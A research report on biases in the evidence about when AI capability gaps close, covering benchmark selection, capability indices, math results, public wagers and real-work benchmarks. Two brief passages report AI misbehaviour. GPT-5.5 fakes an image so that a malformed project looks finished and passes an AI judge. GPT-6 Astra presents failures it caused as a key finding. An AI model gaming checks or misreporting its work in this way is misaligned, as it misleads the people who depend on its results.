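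In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They measured how far each paper's models were behind the best public model at the time of testing, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. Slightly more than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

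The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers didn't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give one and used a model with an index score, the median distance was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for all papers could be anywhere between 3.52 points and the figure based on estimated dates.

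In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the age of the newest model family named in each study's title or abstract. By mid-2026 the average was about 18 months. Researchers were switching to newer models, but not quickly enough to keep up. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a typical age of nine months in a set of 40 hand-picked studies. The ARC-AGI-3 gap closed in less than nine months, so a paper with that delay could have reported it as still open.

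A failure found in an old model may persist in the latest one, and neither Gringras and Salahshoor nor the two smaller studies reran the old experiments to find out. Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether the delay differed between positive and negative findings and found no statistically significant difference. But newer models can usually do what an older model could, and may also succeed where it failed, so even equal delays make the literature as a whole too pessimistic about current systems.

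### Questions chosen because a model missed them

Benchmark designers often test candidate questions on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, is an example. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that its designers removed any question an AI system answered correctly during testing.

This makes the scores hard to interpret. As Bowman points out, if a model makes any mistakes, anyone can build a test on which it scores zero. That score then reflects how the designers chose the questions and is weak evidence of the model's ability. Other models that make similar mistakes will also score badly, however capable they are.

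The same method can make later progress look too fast, because of regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, and the next result is likely to be closer to the average. Suppose a model tries 1,000 questions. It has an even chance of answering 500 of them correctly and no chance on the other 500. On the first attempt it gets 250 right, and the designers remove those, so its score on the remaining 750 is zero. If they test the same model again on those 750, it will get about 125 right, and its score will rise from zero to 17% although the model hasn't changed.

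The selection makes the gap look too wide at first and then seem to close too fast. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, a forum comment, names Humanity's Last Exam as a case where newer models may appear to have improved more than they did. To remove the effect, benchmark designers could retest the original models on the final questions and measure progress from the second score.

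Selecting questions that models get wrong also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model answers 80% of the others correctly. Removing the questions the model gets right leaves 19 sound questions and five faulty ones out of every 100 candidates, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Baack and colleagues cite a review of Humanity's Last Exam which found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Wrong official answers can make a gap look open even after models have learned to answer correctly.

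Humanity's First Exam uses a milder form of selection on questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues gave each initial question to five models, four times each, and kept it if any answer was wrong. The finished benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. The best five of the 18 models they tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

The filter makes that high score less surprising, because a question passes if the five leading models make even one error in 20 attempts between them. If all five were 97% reliable on a question and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 46%. Nearly half of such questions would therefore pass, and the models would still answer them correctly 97% of the time.

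The average for the same five models fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Small error rates would produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers right only 89% of the time. The lower score still matters to anyone who needs a system to work every time. People also make careless mistakes, so whether the score reveals a gap between AI and people depends on how consistent people are on the same questions. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

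### Which bias is better supported?

The answer depends on whether a forecaster wants to know how fast gaps close or which ones are open now.

The evidence better supports the view that the record overstates how quickly gaps close. A list that contains only closed gaps is always right-truncated, because it leaves out gaps that have not closed yet, and the cases people usually cite form such a list. Regression to the mean adds to the bias when benchmark designers choose questions that models missed. The support for late entry and selective reporting is weaker. Late entry clearly affects some benchmarks but not all, and the evidence on announcements shows that developers have an opportunity to hide failures, but not how often they do so.

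The record is more likely to be too pessimistic about whether a particular gap is still open. Studies of thousands of papers show that researchers often test models well behind the best ones, and many of those papers present their findings as facts about AI in general. It makes sense to repeat the test on a current model before using a published failure in a forecast.

These two errors partly offset each other, but they may differ in size. In the example of 100 gaps, suppose that 16 of the 63 apparently open gaps had closed a year ago without anyone noticing. There would be 53 closures and about 205 years at risk, so the estimated time to close would fall from six years to 3.9. That is still more than twice the 1.7 years estimated from the closed cases alone.

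Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI gaps in general, because it requires starting dates for open gaps as well as closed ones. Records of public wagers that include misses as well as hits come closer to providing those dates than any list of closed gaps.

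## Whether abilities nobody targeted improve as well

The main reply to the worry about selection is that one common factor improves performance on most tasks. If so, even a biased record of closed gaps predicts progress on other tasks fairly well.

Researchers can test the reply by comparing tasks developers worked on with tasks they left alone. If scores on both rise at about the same rate, most of the improvement comes from general progress. If only the targeted tasks improve, the record of closed gaps mostly reflects where developers spent their effort.

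### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made such a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, with funding from Google DeepMind. They first needed a common scale, because developers test their models on different benchmarks. Their method gives each AI model m a capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

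score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast scores change around that point, and it is steep when the questions are all about equally hard. With a slope of 4, a model 0.55 units below the difficulty should score 10%, and one 0.55 units above it should score 90%.

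Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Scores determine only relative positions, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

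One number per model explained 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimated rate of progress hardly changed when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. But the method can't predict results on a test that no model has taken, because it uses each benchmark's own scores to help set its difficulty and slope.

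The good fit is also weaker evidence for a common factor than it seems, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two teams at each company work separately on coding and on reading images, and both make progress every year. Coding and image scores will be strongly correlated across several years of models, even though neither team's work helped the other's.

Comparing models within a family avoids some of this problem. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, with the same data and methods, so differences within a generation come mainly from computing power. In three generations of four models each, Ho and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute added about 0.39 units on average, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. That gain didn't require separate work on each benchmark. However, it is a gain in an overall score,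 so a few abilities could have stayed the same or got worse.

### Benchmarks that developers did not report

Ho and colleagues looked for targeting by dividing the benchmarks into two groups. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had ever published its own model's score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks from 2024 onwards to avoid an unfair comparison with old, easy tests.

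That left nine benchmarks in the optimized-for group, including SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). For the other group, the researchers took the ten benchmarks with the most model scores. The candidates for that group included tests of creative writing, computer-aided design and trick questions.

They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. The two estimates are comparable only if they share a fixed point, so the researchers put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups. They repeated this with each of the 19 benchmarks as the anchor (they sometimes refer to 20) and averaged the results.

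Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers optimized for. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at their rate of 0.55 units a year it is 0.22 years, closer to a fifth.

A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers used a permutation test, splitting the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and recording how often the random groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. That share, the p-value, averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. These values are all above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test provides no significant evidence that developers had raised scores on the benchmarks they reported without raising capability elsewhere.

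This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry about selection effects. If most recent progress had come from tuning models to the tests reported in their announcements, scores on unreported tests should have lagged much further behind.

### How much the test could have missed

With only 19 benchmarks, random splits differ a lot, so the test could have missed a fairly large effect. If the random differences follow a bell curve and 0.12 units corresponds to a p-value of 0.22, the true difference would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A forecaster can conclude that targeting probably didn't make a difference of years, but not that it made no difference.

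The grouping is also crude, because a developer may train for a benchmark without publishing the score, or publish a score on a test it never trained for. Both kinds of misclassification make the two groups more alike and shrink the measured difference. Ho and colleagues also left out systems built around one particular benchmark. This was reasonable, since such systems rarely have scores on other tests, but it removed some of the clearest cases of targeting.

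A less obvious limit comes from the formula itself. Suppose every model is weaker by an amount w on some kind of task than it is elsewhere. Then

α × ((C − w) − D) = α × (C − (D + w))

The left side describes a weakness that all the models share, and the right side describes a harder benchmark. Both give the same predicted scores, so a shared weakness is counted as difficulty in the fit. The scale also includes no human scores. AI systems could be far behind people on every unreported benchmark, and the test could still show no difference between the groups, as long as the models' scores rose in step.

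So the test is evidence about whether neglected abilities improve along with the others, which the reply depends on, but not about how far they lag behind people. It also covers neglected abilities only in a limited sense, because all 19 benchmarks have tasks, scoring rules and published results. They came from Epoch AI's collection, which favours tests that are widely used, economically relevant and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues say the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An ability that no developer mentions in an announcement can still be much easier to score than coordinating a merger or managing a slow supplier.

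### More than one factor

In 2025, Greg Burnham used nearly the same data to study how many separate factors are needed to explain benchmark scores. He used principal components analysis, which finds the few independent patterns that account for most of the differences between models. According to Ho and colleagues, two patterns explained most of the variation. The first was general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

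The one-number method's largest errors show the same specialisation. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This is probably because the two companies had different priorities, so developers' choices affect which abilities lead and which lag, even if a common factor raises them all.

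The common factor looks smaller when the tests are more varied and the models more alike. Wang's 31 varied benchmarks were equivalent to about seven independent tests. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that number would imply a correlation of about 0.33, and a single factor would explain about 36% of the variation. Epoch AI's data cover a wider range of models, which accounts for some of the difference between the two results.

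The smaller figure may still be enough for forecasting. A forecaster usually wants to know whether next year's systems will be better than this year's at some neglected task, which depends more on general improvement over time than on differences between this year's leaders. A factor that explains a third of those differences could still account for most of the improvement over time. Studies of scores can't settle this on their own, because they don't separate general progress from the effects of many simultaneous projects.

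### Similar growth from different starting points

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure of progress that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. This is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a system completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the growth may have sped up in 2024.

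Most of the tasks behind that figure involve software and AI research. In 2025 METR also compared nine benchmark domains and found that time horizons doubled at broadly similar rates, although their lengths differed greatly. This supports general progress better than a correlation between scores does, because it compares how fast different abilities grow rather than which models are best at them. However, METR could include only domains with benchmarks, and developers may have been working on many of them.

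AI's performance relative to people can differ sharply even within one field. In a comparison that Margondai and colleagues cite, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research engineering tasks with a two-hour limit, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Newer agents handle much longer tasks, but a statement such as "AI is ahead at research engineering" still needs a time limit. AI is further behind in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

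### Problems without an answer key

Open problems in mathematics provide another kind of test, because nobody wrote them to suit a scoring rule for AI. Developers do target mathematics heavily, as they showed with competition problems, but they can't train on solutions that nobody has found. Success on many open problems would therefore show that ability spreads well beyond the examples used in training.

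AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers in 2026. The most detailed count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2 December 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and checks which have been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

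Ranking by mentions has a big advantage over a list of successes, because problems that remain open are still counted. It also keeps AI companies from choosing the problems. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's Claude models.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A single exception disproves a claim about all numbers or all shapes, and a computer can search through huge numbers of candidates. If most AI results were counterexamples, they would therefore reflect fast search more than broad mathematical ability.

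A large release by OpenAI suggests the same. On 6 October the company published papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the papers four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and 78 of them (21%) were counterexamples. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42% of the results.

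The method was also general. OpenAI said a single AI agent had produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. So OpenAI didn't build a special system for each field, whereas Google DeepMind had built one for geometry at the 2024 olympiad.

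These results are strong evidence that gains in one part of mathematics carry over to others. Training that began with problems whose answers a program could check has led to original proofs in fields with very different methods. A 2024 forecast that progress on contest problems would stay in contests would have been badly wrong.

The 32 results are less informative about whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. Suppose one forecaster believes that a general factor is improving nearly every ability, and another believes that developers have become very good at training mathematical reasoning. Both would expect these results, so seeing them shouldn't much change the odds between the two views. Progress on a task that shares neither the training nor the subject matter, such as negotiating with a hostile supplier, would distinguish the two views far better.

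The proofs also bear on Benson-Tilsen's distinction between solving a problem and inventing a concept that others want to use. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods work together. Four other papers in the release and at least one later paper build on the result. Mathematicians are therefore already using the models' theorems, but this does not yet show them taking new concepts from the models' reasoning, which is the sign Benson-Tilsen asked for.

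### How fame and proof select the problems

Ranking problems by how often they are mentioned removes the companies' choice of problems but introduces another kind of selection. A problem is mentioned often because many mathematicians have worked on it, and models learn from their papers, which contain partial results, related theorems and records of which approaches fail. A weakness that nobody has described has no such literature. Companies also put more effort into famous conjectures, because solving one brings far more publicity than solving an obscure one.

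A conjecture usually becomes famous because good mathematicians have failed to prove it, so the top 100 are probably also harder on average than a random sample of open questions. The bias towards hard problems and the bias towards well-prepared ones have opposite effects, and the count doesn't show which is stronger.

Checkability is a more consistent influence. Every problem on the list has an exact statement and an answer that experts can check. Even within mathematics, some results are easier to check than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, requires answers that a program can verify. Its first set leaned towards combinatorics and number theory because those fields supplied the most suitable problems. A high score on it would be weaker evidence of ability in fields where verification is harder.

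Earlier AI successes came from an even narrower source. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the greatest were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what makes those problems unusual before drawing lessons for the rest of mathematics. The worry that Erdős problems might not be representative was sensible at the time, but later results in other fields have made it less pressing.

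When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems around the start of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. The October release was more informative. Its 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, which Leech and colleagues contrast with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The success rate depends on which problems a company tries and how long it lets the model work, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model got worse. A forecaster needs to know how the attempts were chosen before using either number.

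Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the results up to July 2026 as an existence proof, meaning they show that AI can do important mathematical research but not how widely it can do so. The counts from October and December are much better evidence of how widely it can, but only for questions that people had already stated precisely.

### An ability that starts far behind

Suppose the reply is right and a common factor lifts neglected abilities as fast as the rest. It still doesn't follow that a neglected gap will close soon. If two abilities have time horizons that double at the same rate, the one behind stays behind by the same ratio. The time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

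delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two horizons)

The table gives the delay for METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and for a faster one of four months, which is close to the pace some researchers have seen since 2024.

| Leader's horizon is longer by | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 14 months | 8 months |
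| 10 times | 23 months | 13 months |
| 50 times | 40 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 times | 70 months | 40 months |

The first row also applies to reliability. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability is about a quarter as long as the horizon at 50%. If both horizons grow at the same rate, AI systems will take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it four times in five.

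Even in the last row, the delay is short compared with a human career, so a shared growth rate counts against expecting a weakness to last for decades. But the table assumes that the rates are equal. If the lagging ability doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, it would take 79 months to make up a 50-fold difference, rather than 40. For an ability that starts far behind, even a modest difference in growth rates, too small to notice in a year or two of noisy data, can greatly lengthen the delay.

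Early scores are weak evidence of which case applies. Suppose a model starts 1.65 units below the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 4, a gap that takes three years to close at Epoch AI's rate of progress. The predicted score is 0.1% at first, 1% after one year, 10% after two, 50% after three and 90% after four. For the first year or more, the scores would barely change even though the underlying ability was improving as fast as every other, so they would look much like the scores for an ability that wasn't improving at all.

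Few models scored well on the newest and hardest benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data, so the estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty were very uncertain and probably too high. An unmeasured gap has no scores at all, so its size is even more uncertain. Two forecasters could agree that every horizon doubles every seven months and still disagree by two and a half years about when a gap will close, because one thinks the ability is 50 times behind and the other thinks 1,000 times. Even a rough test of the ability would do more to settle their disagreement than a more precise estimate of the growth rate.

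## Evidence from lists fixed in advance and from sampled work

A forecaster can avoid much of the bias in the record by deciding what to count before seeing the results. One way is to list weaknesses and set a deadline. Every weakness then stays in the count whether or not it is fixed by then, so selective reporting and right truncation can't remove the failures from the record. Another way is to sample tasks from work that people already do. These tasks enter the sample because somebody needed them done, which weakens the link between how easy a weakness is to score and whether anyone records it. People have tried both designs with AI, though some selection remains in each.

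### A wager from 2022

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied with a list of seven milestones:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
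- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first attempt
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away almost as fast as a person, with errors in under 1% of tests
- Tesla self-driving software that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

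Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. One person took each version of the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline.

Losing the bet required AI to reach only two of the seven milestones, so the concessions don't show that it had reached most of them. AI systems reached the olympiad's gold standard in 2025. They had almost certainly passed the MATH threshold by then, since o1 solved about three quarters of the AIME problems in 2024 and most MATH problems are easier. The MMLU milestone is harder to settle, because a model that averages over 90% can still score below 80% on one subject. When Barnett looked back over the list, the dishwashing robot was the only prediction he still defended. The 2026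 estimate that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks suggests he was right about it.

Barnett said he made the other errors because he hadn't looked closely at the benchmarks. The best MATH score at the time of the offer was only 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then, and the researchers had not fine-tuned anything larger. When Barnett finally downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% were routine. APPS had a different flaw, since a program could pass all its tests without being correct. Some of the gaps on the list were therefore smaller than they had looked.

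### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, fixed a more varied list in December 2024. Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the deadline:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
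- do the same for a new novel
- write obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with no invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
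- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

The last three must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide the bet. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so he would need a 91% chance of winning to break even.

Because AI must do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus wins if it can do none of the three prize-level ones, even if it can do the other seven. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. Yet related forecasts on the site gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that AI still could not do the ordinary tasks.

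With about a year left, progress is clearest on the proofs. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's new model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The wager's test is broader, since a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The video game task also looks close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The models have less information about the sequel, which came out in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of runs at its hardest setting. Top players win about 95%, though the wager requires only the basics. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models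 showed little sign of learning from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly.

AI has helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems, so the judges of the discovery task may have to decide whether any of those results is important enough and whether people helped too much. AI has had no comparable success with books or screenplays. On both lists, AI succeeded first at tasks with exact answers and has been slower at physical work and work that people judge by taste.

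### Who writes the list

Fixing a list in advance stops people from dropping failures later, but it doesn't make the items representative. Four of the seven 2022 milestones were scores on existing benchmarks or contests, so they were easy to check and developers already had reasons to work on them. Barnett said good concrete bets about AI were very hard to write, and anyone who wants to avoid a dispute will prefer items with a clear result.

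Marcus and Brundage could include screenplays because they let judges decide the result. But they excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The dishwashing robot suggests that leaving these out removed some of the items that would have taken AI longest to achieve.

Publishing a list can also lead developers to focus on the tasks it names. Marcus and Brundage were more worried that nobody would attempt a task with no commercial value. Under their rules, judges count a task as done if someone could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no one has. This reduces the effect of uneven attention, but judges must estimate what an untried project would achieve.

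Sceptics wrote or helped to write both lists, and presumably chose tasks they expected to remain unsolved. A gap closed on such a list is stronger evidence of general progress than one closed on a list of promising benchmarks, provided that the sceptic understood the task. Such lists may be getting harder to write. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, and so are harder to describe.

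### Tasks from paid work

Sampling tasks from real work avoids having to guess where AI will fail. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, based on their own work. Each task takes a person about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie.

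The best models were approaching professional quality when the benchmark came out. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. On average, each project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. The projects include animating a set of earbuds and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

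GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both consist of valuable digital work, yet their top scores in February 2026 were 74% and 4% respectively. GDPval is mostly research and writing. The Remote Labor Index favours multimedia, where models are weaker, because its designers needed results that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. Even here, the need to grade the work affected which jobs were included. A different choice of jobs can move the score by 70 points, so "AI performance on real work" has no single value.

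Some of the rise to 15.8% may come from the harness. Early systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4% after the designers had extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably explain most of the increase.

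The same team also tried to automate the grading. They tuned an AI judge until its average pass rate for four older systems matched that of human evaluators, then used it on two new models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a room with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, which is the kind of computer use that AI agents are still bad at. Training a model on this judge's verdicts would therefore reward work that only looks finished.

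### A larger sample of office tasks

The broadest sample comes from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of job tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on realistic examples of 6,648 of these tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings from workers with experience of each job. A response counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

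The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take five minutes to 24 hours, it rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that continued, models would succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because progress may slow.

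This sample left out some of the hardest work before anyone tested a model. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen the catalogue and kept only tasks that had a text component and on which, by GPT-4's estimate, AI would save at least 10% of a worker's time. Raters also saw only the finished text, so they couldn't tell whether its advice would have worked. Among the tasks that passed the filter, the success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the written parts of installation and repair.

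### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* explains that he deliberately picked tasks that should be hard for AI. They therefore weren't a fair sample of his job.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, its own Google account and one attempt. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would need a model to meet 100% of the criteria before handing a task over to it.

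The remaining 35% can include the most important part of a task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human reviewer would have to notice the mistake and redo the analysis.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

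The 17-point difference suggests that a single capability score can miss a lot about performance on real jobs. Some of the difference may be luck, because the test has only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. A mistake that lowers the score on one task by 55 points lowers the average by five.

The lack of any success also depends partly on which tasks remain in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing it makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but an estimate of how often gaps close should include it.

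### Has sampled work improved more slowly?

Percentage points compare these results poorly because scores near 0% or 100% have little room to move. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), correct for this, so a rise from 1% to 10% counts about as much as one from 50% to 92%. The dates in the table are approximate, and the scores in its first two rows come from the report's earlier account of AIME and the ARC puzzles.

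| Tasks | How chosen | Change in best score | Time | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition | 13% to 74% | 4 months | 8.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Benchmark | 3% to 89% | 15 months | 4.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 2.5% to 15.8% | 8 months | 3.0 |
| O\*NET text tasks | Job catalogue | 60% to 70% | 15 months | 0.35 |

By this measure, the freelance projects improved about two thirds as fast as ARC-AGI-2 and a third as fast as AIME. The office tasks improved 13 to 25 times more slowly than the two chosen benchmarks. Those benchmarks are famous partly because their scores rose quickly, so the gap would be smaller with a typical benchmark. The data also cover different periods, and the O\*NET data end before the large gains of 2026.

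A more basic problem is that scores on a varied set of tasks should rise more slowly even if the underlying ability is growing just as fast. In Epoch AI's capability formula, log-odds rise at the rate of capability growth multiplied by the benchmark's slope. At 0.55 units of capability a year, the table implies a slope of about 8 for ARC-AGI-2 and 0.6 for the office tasks. The ARC puzzles resemble one another, so models go quickly from failing most of them to solving most of them. Office tasks range from trivial to very hard, so models pass them a few at a time. The slower rise therefore isn't evidence that AI is learning office work more slowly, but it does mean models could take years longer to master the last office tasks than the typical one.

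The same office data seem to show very fast progress when measured by task length. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's long-run figure of seven months. The doubling time is short because length has little effect in the office sample, where making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27. The rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over 15 months adds 0.44, which offsets a 43-fold increase in length, or more than five doublings.

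On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't suit such varied work. Models can finish some long coding projects in minutes but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast that measures an AI system's lag in doublings of task length may work for software but shouldn't be applied to this kind of work.

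Comparing the same model on different tests avoids the problem of dates. Claude Fable 5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-2 and 16% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but couldn't reliably do Epoch AI's work. Chosen benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath are a poor guide to how much paid work models can finish, whatever they show about the speed of progress.

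### What a sample of jobs leaves out

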